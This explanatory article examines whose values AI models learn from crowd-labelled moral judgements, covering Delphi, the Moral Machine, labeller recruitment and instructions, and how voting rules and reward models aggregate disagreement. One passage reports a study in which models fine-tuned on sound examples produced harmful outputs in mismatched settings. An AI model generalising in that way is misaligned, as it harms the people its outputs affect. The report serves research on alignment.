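# Whose values a model learns from human-labelled moral judgements, and who is accountable for them

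## What it means to train a model on moral judgements

Developers train some AI systems on moral judgements, meaning people's answers to questions about whether an act is right, wrong or acceptable, or which of several acts is better. Researchers collect the answers, usually from paid workers online, and developers adjust a model until its outputs resemble them. Researchers can also use the answers to test a model by measuring how often it matches what people said. Only some people are ever asked, which raises the questions of whose values the model learns and who is accountable for those values when it helps control a car or a power grid.

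Most people would probably call it irresponsible to drive a friend to the airport without a licence, but some would be thinking of the law and others of the friend's safety.

Before a developer can use that answer, someone has to put it in a fixed form. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) paid workers to do this on a large scale. Each worker read a short everyday situation, often from an advice column or a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and wrote a "rule of thumb", which joins a judgement ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). Workers also marked each rule on points such as whether the act was good or bad and whether it was legal. In this format the airport answer becomes "it's irresponsible" joined to "driving a friend to the airport without a licence", plus a mark for "bad", and most of the reason is lost. The result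 is a label, a judgement attached to an example so that a model can learn from it or be scored on it.

These rules of thumb became the largest source of training data for Delphi, a research system that predicts people's moral judgements. *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how software rewrote each rule in several ways. "Change plans if there's a good reason", labelled "it's okay", also became a question, and then a longer question that included the surrounding situation. Other rewrites flipped the judgement, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became the claim that doing so is rude, with "no, it is kind" as the right answer. About 292,000 rules of thumb yielded some 1.45 million examples this way, roughly five per rule, and our airport labeller saw only the one they wrote.

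Delphi also produced moral judgements about situations outside its training data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, include driving a friend to the airport among these situations. Delphi's output was "it is considerate" for driving the friend there in the morning, and "it is irresponsible" for doing so "without bringing your license".

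### From labels to outputs

The method that carries a model from labelled cases to unlabelled ones is supervised learning. A developer pairs many inputs with the outputs people gave for them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its own outputs come close. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, write Delphi's data as pairs $(s_n, j_n)$, a situation and a person's judgement of it, and presume that training meant making this sum as large as possible:

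$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

Here $p(j \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to judgement $j$ for situation $s$. If the model gives "irresponsible" a probability of 0.2, the airport example contributes about −1.6 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.6 raises the contribution to about −0.5. Training consists of a very long series of small adjustments like this one.

Now suppose ten people judge the airport trip, seven call it wrong and three call it fine, and the developer keeps all ten labels. Their part of the sum is $7\log p + 3\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of "wrong". This is highest at $p = 0.7$, so the model does best by reproducing the split among its labellers, whether or not the seven were right. This is why Talat and colleagues expect such a model only to mimic the population behind the data.

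Delphi's developers began with a base model, a model already trained on large amounts of general data (here Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of data, first on common-sense questions and then on the moral judgements. How much the moral fine-tuning added is somewhat unclear. When Jiang and colleagues used only about 1,400 training examples, a thousandth of the full set, the model's outputs still matched unseen labels 86.9% of the time. The full set raised this to about 93%. This must be partly because many everyday cases are easy, but some of the agreement presumably comes from the base model's training text, whose writers nobody had hired to judge anything.

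Labels can also be comparative. Preference data record which of two or more options is better, or by how much, and Delphi's training included about 23,600 such comparisons. A comparison does not show whether any of the options is permissible. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that someone who counts lives and someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the consequences would both rank the acts in that order, even though they disagree about whether the first is permissible.

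When a model judges a case that nobody labelled, it extrapolates from the labelled ones, and its output can be one that every labeller would reject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models only on examples of behaviour that was sound in its own setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of bad outputs rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, with no bad labels in the training data to account for the rise.

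### Three meanings of "encode"

The claim that a model "encodes" its labellers' values may be about what the model predicts, how it behaves or what is inside it. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The claim about prediction is that a model's outputs match one group's judgements better than another's. This is a modest claim, because a single model can often imitate several groups on request. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved the answers of five of the seven models closer to the average for the group described. Without a profile, the models' answers largely resembled one another's. So a model may predict a group's judgements well when the prompt names the group, but not act on that group's values otherwise.

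The claim about behaviour is that the model's outputs move in the direction the group prefers. It is easy to make outputs move, but they may not move in that direction. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) asked models to rate texts as members of a given group would, and the ratings shifted in a direction with no reliable tie to that group. The models' politeness ratings had started too low, averaging 0.38 against a human mean of 0.58, so a general increase looked like an improvement. On offensiveness, the more a model's ratings rose, the further they moved from the group's (a correlation of −0.93). Someone who had tested only politeness could easily have concluded that the models had taken on the groups' views.

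The strongest claim is that the model holds an internal representation of the values. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on subgroups' numerical survey answers also helped on cases outside the training distribution and carried over in part to open-ended writing. It infers that training changed the model's internal representation of a persona's values. That may be right, but the inference rests only on outputs, and a collection of narrower habits might produce the same ones. Fraser and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Schramowski and colleagues, who examined the internal representations of language models such as GPT-3 and found a "moral direction" that corresponds to people's ratings of how socially acceptable various phrases are. This is decent evidence that the models represent something about social norms, but it does not establish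 whose norms they are. A follow-up across several languages left it unclear whether the norms differed much between languages.

What a model does and why it does it matter more than its internal workings when deciding who should answer for a system. A workable definition is that a model encodes a group's values if its outputs follow that group's judgements and would differ if another group had supplied the data. One way to test the second condition is to have a different group label the data, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the outputs change.

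*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) has a compact notation for such a set-up:

$$\pi_g = \mathcal{M}(\pi_0, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

The base model $\pi_0$ and the procedure $\mathcal{M}$ stay the same, and only $\mathcal{D}_g$, the data from group $g$, varies. If models trained on two groups' data differ by more than two runs on the same group's data would, the difference comes from the people who supplied the data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports, for example, that models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's. The gap was small (0.035 on the study's toxicity measure) but consistent across seven model architectures.

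The test misses some influences. Swapping two groups changes nothing where they give the same answers, so *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* dropped questions on which all the groups it compared shared the same most common answer. A null result may therefore mean that the groups agree, or that the base model's influence outweighed theirs. The test also detects only the influence of whoever was swapped. Data sources include the labellers, the people who wrote the examples, and the organisation that chose the examples and wrote the instructions. If only the labellers are swapped, the influence of the other sources is present in both models, so comparing the models doesn't reveal it.

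### When a description starts to decide

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model. A descriptive claim is about what people believe (people think abandoning babies is bad), while a normative claim is about what one ought to do (abandoning babies *is* bad). The training fits the descriptive reading well enough, since supervised learning rewards only agreement with the labellers, but the outputs fit it less well. In the airport case, Delphi answered "it is irresponsible", without mentioning who thinks so. Talat and colleagues argue that a system built to give moral verdicts on any act a user types in is unavoidably normative, whatever its makers intend.

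In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has collected moral views since 1981 and published the dominant answers by country, but publishing these answers doesn't mean its staff endorse them. The comparison seems fair as long as a person reads the output, knows roughly where it came from and remains free to disagree.

A model's predictions of people's moral judgements stop being only descriptive once a machine acts on them, as happened in the Delphi project itself. Jiang and colleagues attached Delphi to a story-writing model. The writing model generated several candidate sentences, Delphi scored them, and the software kept the most morally positive. The software was therefore selecting sentences by the predicted approval of American crowdworkers. If the candidates were manoeuvres for a car, the same arrangement would turn a description of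 some people's opinions into an instruction, without anyone having to argue that those opinions ought to govern the car.

### Who stands in the chain

Several parties have a role in turning people's moral judgements into a system that affects others. The labeller, also called an annotator or a rater, supplies the judgement. The requester commissions the labels, chooses the examples and writes the instructions. The developer trains the model or builds the system around it. The deployer, such as a robotaxi company or a grid operator, puts the system to use. A regulator sets rules for the others and can penalise those who break them. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles, and some of the parties never meet. The developers of Delphi took their labels from existing datasets and, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, had no direct access to the people who had supplied them.

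"Who answers for it?" can also be a question about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for what one did or failed to do. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A party can have one without another. A company can owe damages for an accident for which nobody there deserves much blame, and a labeller who clicked carelessly may deserve a little blame while owing no one an explanation. Talat and colleagues note that crowdworkers can in principle answer for the judgements they gave, but that a model trained on those judgements produces new ones, which no individual holds or is accountable for.

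A person who puts a moral question to a chatbot has chosen to ask and can ignore the reply. People affected by autonomous vehicles and infrastructure may have no such choice. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car never agreed to the system, and neither did a household that loses power because software ranked it below another in a shortage, yet both bear the risk of a bad decision. Talat and colleagues warn that if a Delphi-like model were built into an autonomous system, even its user would have little room to contest what it did. A bystander would have less, and might not know that a moral judgement was involved. Asking the public first does not solve this problem, because most people who cross a road never took part in the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked volunteers whom a self-driving car should spare.

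## Who labels the data and what they are asked

Before anyone trains a model on moral judgements, whoever commissions the labels has to decide which cases to write, whom to recruit, what to tell the labellers and which answers to accept. Any of these decisions can change the labels, even if no labeller's views change. The Moral Machine is a good example because its designers published a detailed account of how they built it.

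### Which cases get written

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

Software assembled each dilemma from 20 characters, including doctors, executives, a criminal, a homeless person, a baby in a pushchair, a dog and a cat. For a dilemma about gender, it picked a random number of female characters, from one to five, and put their male counterparts on the other side, so two female doctors and a girl might face two male doctors and a boy. It then chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two each on species, gender, age, fitness,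 social status and number of lives, plus one in which everything was random. With nine attributes varying, there were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

The designers' choice of attributes already reflected a view about what might matter. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not show that they cared whether the car's owner had neglected the brakes, because no dilemma varied that. Body size came up as often as the number of lives at stake. To generate the dilemmas about status, the designers sorted characters into three levels of "social value", with homeless people and criminals at the bottom and pregnant women, executives and doctors at the top. Awad and colleagues say that the levels reflect widespread perceptions, which they do not endorse. That's a reasonable defence, but the dilemmas about status that visitors saw were still built on that ranking.

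The visitor also had more certain information than a car would have. Each character was definitely a child, an executive or some other type of person, and every collision was sure to be fatal. The site had icons for injuries and unknown outcomes, but the part that gathered the data used only the icon for death. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. It limits what a developer can learn from the answers. Suppose a car's sensors give a 60% chance that a figure is a child, and swerving would put an adult at a 10% risk of serious injury. A preference for saving a child over an adult, when one of them must die, does not settle what the car should do.

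To measure each preference, the researchers took the difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age it was

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = 0.49$$

One side always died, and visitors spared the younger side about 75% of the time. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

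### Who is recruited

About 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site between June 2016 and December 2017. They were self-selected visitors who had heard about it. Most of those who filled in its optional survey had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% were women.

Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match the US population on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for whatever makes some people choose to answer these questions in their free time.

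Where the visitors lived made more difference. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women and the physically fit. All three clusters had a similar, moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally.

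Most datasets of moral judgements draw on far fewer places. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which collected ratings of how acceptable an action is in a pictured setting, used only raters from the US and UK. It defends the pool as varied in age, gender, education and politics, but both countries fall in the Moral Machine's Western cluster, so the pool probably misses much of the variation that Awad and colleagues found. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) aims to test models' moral reasoning across cultures with tweets in four languages. Portuguese had two labellers, while English, Italian and Persian had one each. The researchers discussed the labels with the labellers as they worked, but a model's score on the 608 Persian tweets still measures how well it matches one person's labels.

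Some companies choose labellers who agree with them. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of training chatbots on preference data. It reports that when OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Meta tested whether applicants to label data for its Llama 2 model were aligned with its guidelines on sensitive topics, and that it did not disclose how many labellers it used or who they were. Screening is useful because some people click carelessly, but a test of agreement on sensitive topics will also remove careful people who disagree.

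### What the instructions say

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same case differently when asked a factual question (say, whether a comment contains an insult) than when asked a normative one (whether the comment breaks a rule against insults). Developers often use factual labels to train models that make normative judgements, which introduces errors.

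People's answers also depend on whether they are asked what is moral or what they would buy. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys with 1,928 US participants, who received 25 cents each. In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third (259 people), participants imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car was only 19 out of 100 if it would sacrifice them and their relative, compared with 50 if it would protect its passengers at the pedestrians' expense.

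In the fourth survey, 267 people each divided 100 points among different ways of programming the car. They gave the car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but 33 as a car to buy themselves. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, even when the car would save ten lives.

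A manufacturer that asks people which car they would buy will collect labels that favour passengers, while a regulator that asks which is more moral will collect labels that favour pedestrians, even though both could truthfully say they had asked the public.

Instructions can even replace the labeller's judgement with the requester's. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers watched the work, sometimes joined in, and carried out 24 interviews, some of them with managers at larger labelling companies and staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images. They then coded the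 transcripts and field notes, merging recurring themes until one, which they named "imposition of meaning", connected the others.

Staff at two labelling companies, one in Sofia and one in Buenos Aires, defined quality as doing what the client expects. In Sofia, a client wanted the faces in ordinary phone photos sorted by sex, age and one of seven ethnicities. The worker who ran the project found it easy because the client's email contained everything he needed. In Buenos Aires, a prospective client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, and the team spent its effort guessing which categories the client would like. Labellers there took doubts to a reviewer, who asked the team leader, who asked a quality analyst, who asked the client. One reviewer, Elisabeth, remembered being entirely sure of an interpretation until a client rejected it, and then concluding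 that she had been wrong all along.

None of this was moral labelling, and people may hold moral views more firmly than views about what counts as an SUV. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) comes closer to moral labelling. It draws on 210 instruction documents and interviews with 55 people, most of them workers on three platforms in Venezuela or at a company in Argentina. Many hate-speech tasks defined hate by the groups that US law protects. Gonzalo, a worker on one of the platforms, gave "kick the latinos out" as an example of a sentence that a requester would not regard as hateful, though a Latino might well disagree. Requesters mark a label as wrong if it differs from their own view, so workers who depend on the income have good reason to enter labels they don't believe.

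In its 2022 account of InstructGPT, which Coyne quotes, OpenAI wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions about hard cases. Coyne calls this extension, because the labellers extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, though the researchers also discussed hard cases with them. Coyne reads this as treating labels as evidence from which the designers might learn that they were mistaken. A representative group of labellers could also have authority, meaning some right to settle the matter, but Coyne doubts that a lone labeller has any. Choosing labellers who agree with the designers would undermine that authority, because it depends on the group's independence.

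It can therefore be misleading to say that a model learns "the labellers' values". If a requester screens labellers for agreement, writes the rules and counts departures as errors, the values in the labels are largely the requester's. Replacing the labellers with another group that follows the same rules would not reveal those values. Coyne also warns that a company can present such labels as independent judgements, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it still has.

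*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) points out that detailed instructions have the advantage of stating explicitly the belief that labellers must apply, so anyone who can read the guidelines can dispute it.

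Labels depend on more than the written guidelines. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people with the same detailed instructions marked which of 150 passages were moralising. The two student assistants marked 23–24% of them, and the three project experts marked 38% on average. Five people are too few for the exact gap to mean much, but it probably arose because the experts had absorbed a broader definition through working on the project, while the students still used the everyday one.

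### Which answers are allowed

The Moral Machine accepted only two answers, stay or swerve, so a visitor who thought that a car should ignore age and status could not say so. The measured preferences may still be real, because people who ignored age when choosing would have spared the younger side about half the time, pulling the figure of 0.49 towards zero. But someone can believe that a car ought to treat everyone equally and still pick the child when forced to choose.

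Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised method that let people ask for equal treatment. People overwhelmingly did, and wanted cars to disregard gender, age and status. The Moral Machine's own survey had sliders for how much each attribute should matter, and a slider left in the middle would have expressed much the same view. Awad and colleagues did not analyse those answers in their article, so its results rest on the forced choices. Researchers later used the data to build a voting system. A system that followed the forced choices would favour the young, while one that followed Bigman and Gray's participants would ignore age.

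Finer scales and longer lists of options help, but they add their own assumptions. Trager and colleagues asked labellers to choose up to three of ten categories, such as harm, cheating or betrayal, which come from a psychological theory that divides morality into five domains. Liberty is not one of the five, though some other datasets include it. A labeller who objected to a tweet because it threatened people's freedom had to choose another category or label the tweet non-moral.

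Labellers also answer questions on which they have no settled view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. It warns that if people's answers are unstable, a tool trained on a single round of them may not match what those people want. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing purely random noise should have left most of the majorities unchanged, and they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Consistent labellers are not necessarily wiser, but a requester who keeps everyone may be recording guesses as values.

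### How well demographics predict a label

Labellers' age, sex, race and nationality are fairly poor guides to how a particular person will label, although people who worry about whose values a dataset contains usually ask for these details. Nearly 493,000 Moral Machine visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views, and Awad and colleagues found that none of these had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. For instance, men were slightly less inclined than women to spare female characters, but both groups preferred to spare them.

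*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts to an AI system. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in the ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed traits to combine (as when education strengthens the effect of empathy). Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%, partly because the researchers chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. But since everyone rated every prompt, the variation explained by prompt features can be set aside, and traits still account for only about 3% of the rest, or 9% in combination.

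*Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict individuals' ratings of texts. Adding gender, age, race and education barely improved the predictions, but training on a person's own earlier ratings helped much more. *Who and What?* (2026) found that how much labellers cared about protecting vulnerable people, a moral attitude, was the only trait that predicted labels on its own in both halves of a set of labellers. Country and social class mattered mainly in combination with other factors.

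If demographics do badly, something closer to values might do better. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model then used this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings. To compare kinds of information about a rater, they measured how much each one reduced the prediction error:

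$$I(g) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g)$$

The first term is the average error of a model that predicts the rating $Y$ from the item $X$ alone. The second is the average error of a model that also uses $g$, which may be a profile, a list of demographic traits or some of the person's past ratings. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If using $g$ typically raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, it reduces the error by about 0.18, from 0.69 to 0.51.

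Past ratings were generally the most useful information for predicting a rater's answers, and on the four larger of the six datasets the best profiles kept over 70% of that predictive value. Demographics added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The researchers then sorted raters into a few groups, each with one shared profile. On ratings of toxic chatbot conversations (160 raters), two such groups predicted people's answers better than grouping them by country, the best demographic split. Four groups predicted answers better than religiosity did on hate speech, and better than ideology did on political opinions. In the toxicity data, the groups had almost the same demographic makeup and differed mainly in how sensitive their members were to toxicity in general.

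There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. First, a profile is built from a person's own ratings, which gives it an advantage over age or sex in predicting their other ratings, and some of what it captures may be a labelling habit rather than a value. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) finds that some people apply moral labels freely and others sparingly. Second, the only dataset of explicit moral judgements that Sorensen and colleagues used had no demographics, and they treated each value, right or duty in it, rather than each person, as a rater. Their comparison with demographics therefore comes from data on toxicity, hate speech and political opinion. The result probably holds for moral judgements too, since demographics made little difference in the Moral Machine, but nobody has shown that it does.

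Demographic traits that predict an individual's labels poorly can still matter for a model, because it is trained on many people's labels. If a single trait that split the raters in half accounted for the whole 2.3% in *PluriHarms*, the averages of the two halves would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a fair number of borderline cases across a threshold. So a requester has reason to recruit evenly across demographic groups. But a pool with the right mix of ages, sexes and races could still consist almost entirely of people with a high tolerance for insults, and the requester would have to ask about their values or look at how they label to find out.

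## How disagreeing answers become one training signal

People who label the same example under the same instructions often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), about three people rated each of 1,761 chatbot replies on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity, and the raters differed in 85.3% of cases. To train one model on such data, a developer needs an aggregation rule, which turns the differing labels into one training signal.

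The usual rule is majority vote. In the airport example, where seven of ten labellers said "wrong", the model would train on "wrong" alone. This discards the size of the majority, so a six-to-four split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

Averaging numerical ratings keeps some of the strength of people's views, but it can produce a rating that nobody gave. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting disagreement. For one item, four people rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average of 1.25 looks like a hesitant yes, although two of them said no and the other two were fairly sure of yes.

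Full-consensus filtering keeps only the examples on which every labeller agrees. The remaining labels are dependable, but the model learns nothing from contested cases, and few examples may remain. The filter would remove about 85% of Ali and colleagues' data.

A soft label keeps the whole split, so training on it has the same effect as training on all ten airport labels. But it discards who gave which answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly.

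Some researchers instead train a model to predict each labeller's answers separately. This preserves both the disagreement and who held each view, but it requires many labels from each person and produces one prediction per labeller, when a developer may want a single answer.

### Brake, swerve or continue

With more than two options, the rule for combining rankings can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 labellers rank three manoeuvres for a car in an emergency. Fifty-five rank braking first, then swerving, then continuing. The other 45 rank swerving first, then continuing, then braking, perhaps because they worry about a lorry close behind.

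One approach is to hold a majority vote on each pair of options. Brake beats swerve by 55 to 45 and beats continue by the same margin, so brake wins. Borda scoring instead gives an option two points each time someone ranks it first, one point for second place and none for last. Swerve gets 90 points from the 45 people who rank it first and 55 from the 55 who rank it second, so it wins by 145 points to brake's 110.

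| | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Pairwise votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 110 | 145 | 45 |

Both rules count everyone equally, and neither is mistaken. Pairwise voting gives the majority its first choice, while Borda scoring favours the option that nobody ranks last over one that 45 people rank last. Someone who thinks the majority should get its way will want the car to brake, while someone who dislikes forcing a large minority to accept its worst outcome will want the car to swerve. The labels can't settle which rule to use, so whoever picks it is making a value judgement that none of the 100 labellers was asked to make.

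### The rule inside preference learning

Developers who train on preference data rarely think of themselves as choosing a voting rule. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score, called a reward, and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$, and $r(a)$ is the reward of $a$. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the reward of $a$ is higher by 1. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the comparisons as closely as possible.

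The formula assumes that people share the same underlying scores and that their disagreements are noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people want different things and the developer pools their comparisons, the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to come up, that data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any option any score.

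*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof, which relies on the fact that, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually got in the comparisons. Options with more wins therefore get higher rewards, and an option's Borda points are its total wins (brake's 110 are 55 against swerve and 55 against continue).

If we fix brake's reward at 0, the best fit to the 100 labellers' votes gives swerve a reward of about 0.53 and continue about −0.99. The model then predicts that 63% of people prefer swerving to braking, when only 45% do. No three scores can match all three votes, and the unanimous preference for swerve over continue raises swerve's reward.

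The next stage of training makes this worse. Developers adjust the final model to favour high-reward outputs, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong training magnifies small gaps in reward. Under the standard formula, with a strength setting of 10 and a model that is initially equally likely to choose either option, swerving would become about 200 times as likely as braking, even though most labellers prefer braking.

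Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair, then fit the rewards to the winners. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win. In this case the rule puts brake first, so taking the majority vote reverses the decision, even though a developer might well regard that step as routine data cleaning.

The winner also depends on which options are listed. With only brake and swerve, brake wins under either rule. Adding continue, which everybody ranks below swerve, makes swerve the Borda winner. How often each option appears can also change the winner, because an option's score is then its win rate against the options it was actually compared with, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains. If the software drew continue less than a tenth of the time and the other two equally often, brake would win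 again.

Near-duplicates can also change the winner. Suppose the car's software proposes nine slightly different swerves, and labellers are evenly split between any two of them. Most of each swerve's comparisons are then ties with other swerves, and brake beats every swerve. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options in crowded regions, but someone still has to decide how similar two options must be to count as crowded.

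In practice, a reward model scores every option with the same set of parameters, so it can't set each option's score independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model with this restriction can even rank two options against the unanimous preference of its labellers. For example, all 100 people could prefer swerving to continuing, and the fitted model could still score continuing higher. The proof shows only that this can happen, and it is probably rare.

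### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which option people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority needs the information badly. Each comparison counts equally, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

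The braking example has the same gap. Suppose the 55 would rate brake 10 out of 10, swerve 9 and continue 0, while the 45 would rate swerve 10, continue 5 and brake 0. Swerve then averages about 9.5 and brake 5.5. But the 55 might rate swerve only 1, and the 45 might rate swerve 10, continue 9 and brake 8. Brake would then average 9.1 and swerve about 5.1. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell which case is real from any amount of ranking data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairwise comparisons. They also caution that giving strong feelings full weight could be dangerous, since it would favour whoever holds the most extreme views.

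Collecting more than one comparison from each labeller can help. With only one each, an indifferent population produces the same data as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeller are enough to recover the mix of views, but only under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

Borda scoring also gives people a reason to lie. The 55 who want the car to brake could falsely rank swerve last, and brake would win with 110 points to continue's 100 and swerve's 90. If the other 45 expected this, they could falsely rank continue first, since they would rather continue than brake. Continue would then win with 145 points, and all 100 people would get something they consider worse than swerving. Paid labellers who don't know what their labels are for have little reason to try this, but a lobby group might have a strong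 reason if it knew the labels would affect how cars behave.

### A voting system for vehicle dilemmas

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the Moral Machine's data to build a voting system that makes each stage of aggregation explicit. They began with 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, which recorded whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of the 20 character types, and how many there were in total.

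They then fitted a separate model to each voter. It consists of a list of weights $\beta_i$, one for each feature, and the voter's utility for an outcome $x$ is the weighted sum $\beta_i^{\top} x$ plus some random noise. The probability that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\left(\beta_i^{\top}(x - z)\right)$$

where $\Phi$, like the Bradley–Terry formula, turns a gap in utility into a probability. Take a voter with a weight of −1 for each adult killed and −1.5 for each child. Killing two adults scores −2 and killing one child scores −1.5, so the model gives a 69% chance that this voter would let the child die.

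A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the third step combines them in advance by averaging the weights:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

At run time, the system computes $\bar{\beta}^{\top} x$ for each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this only as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

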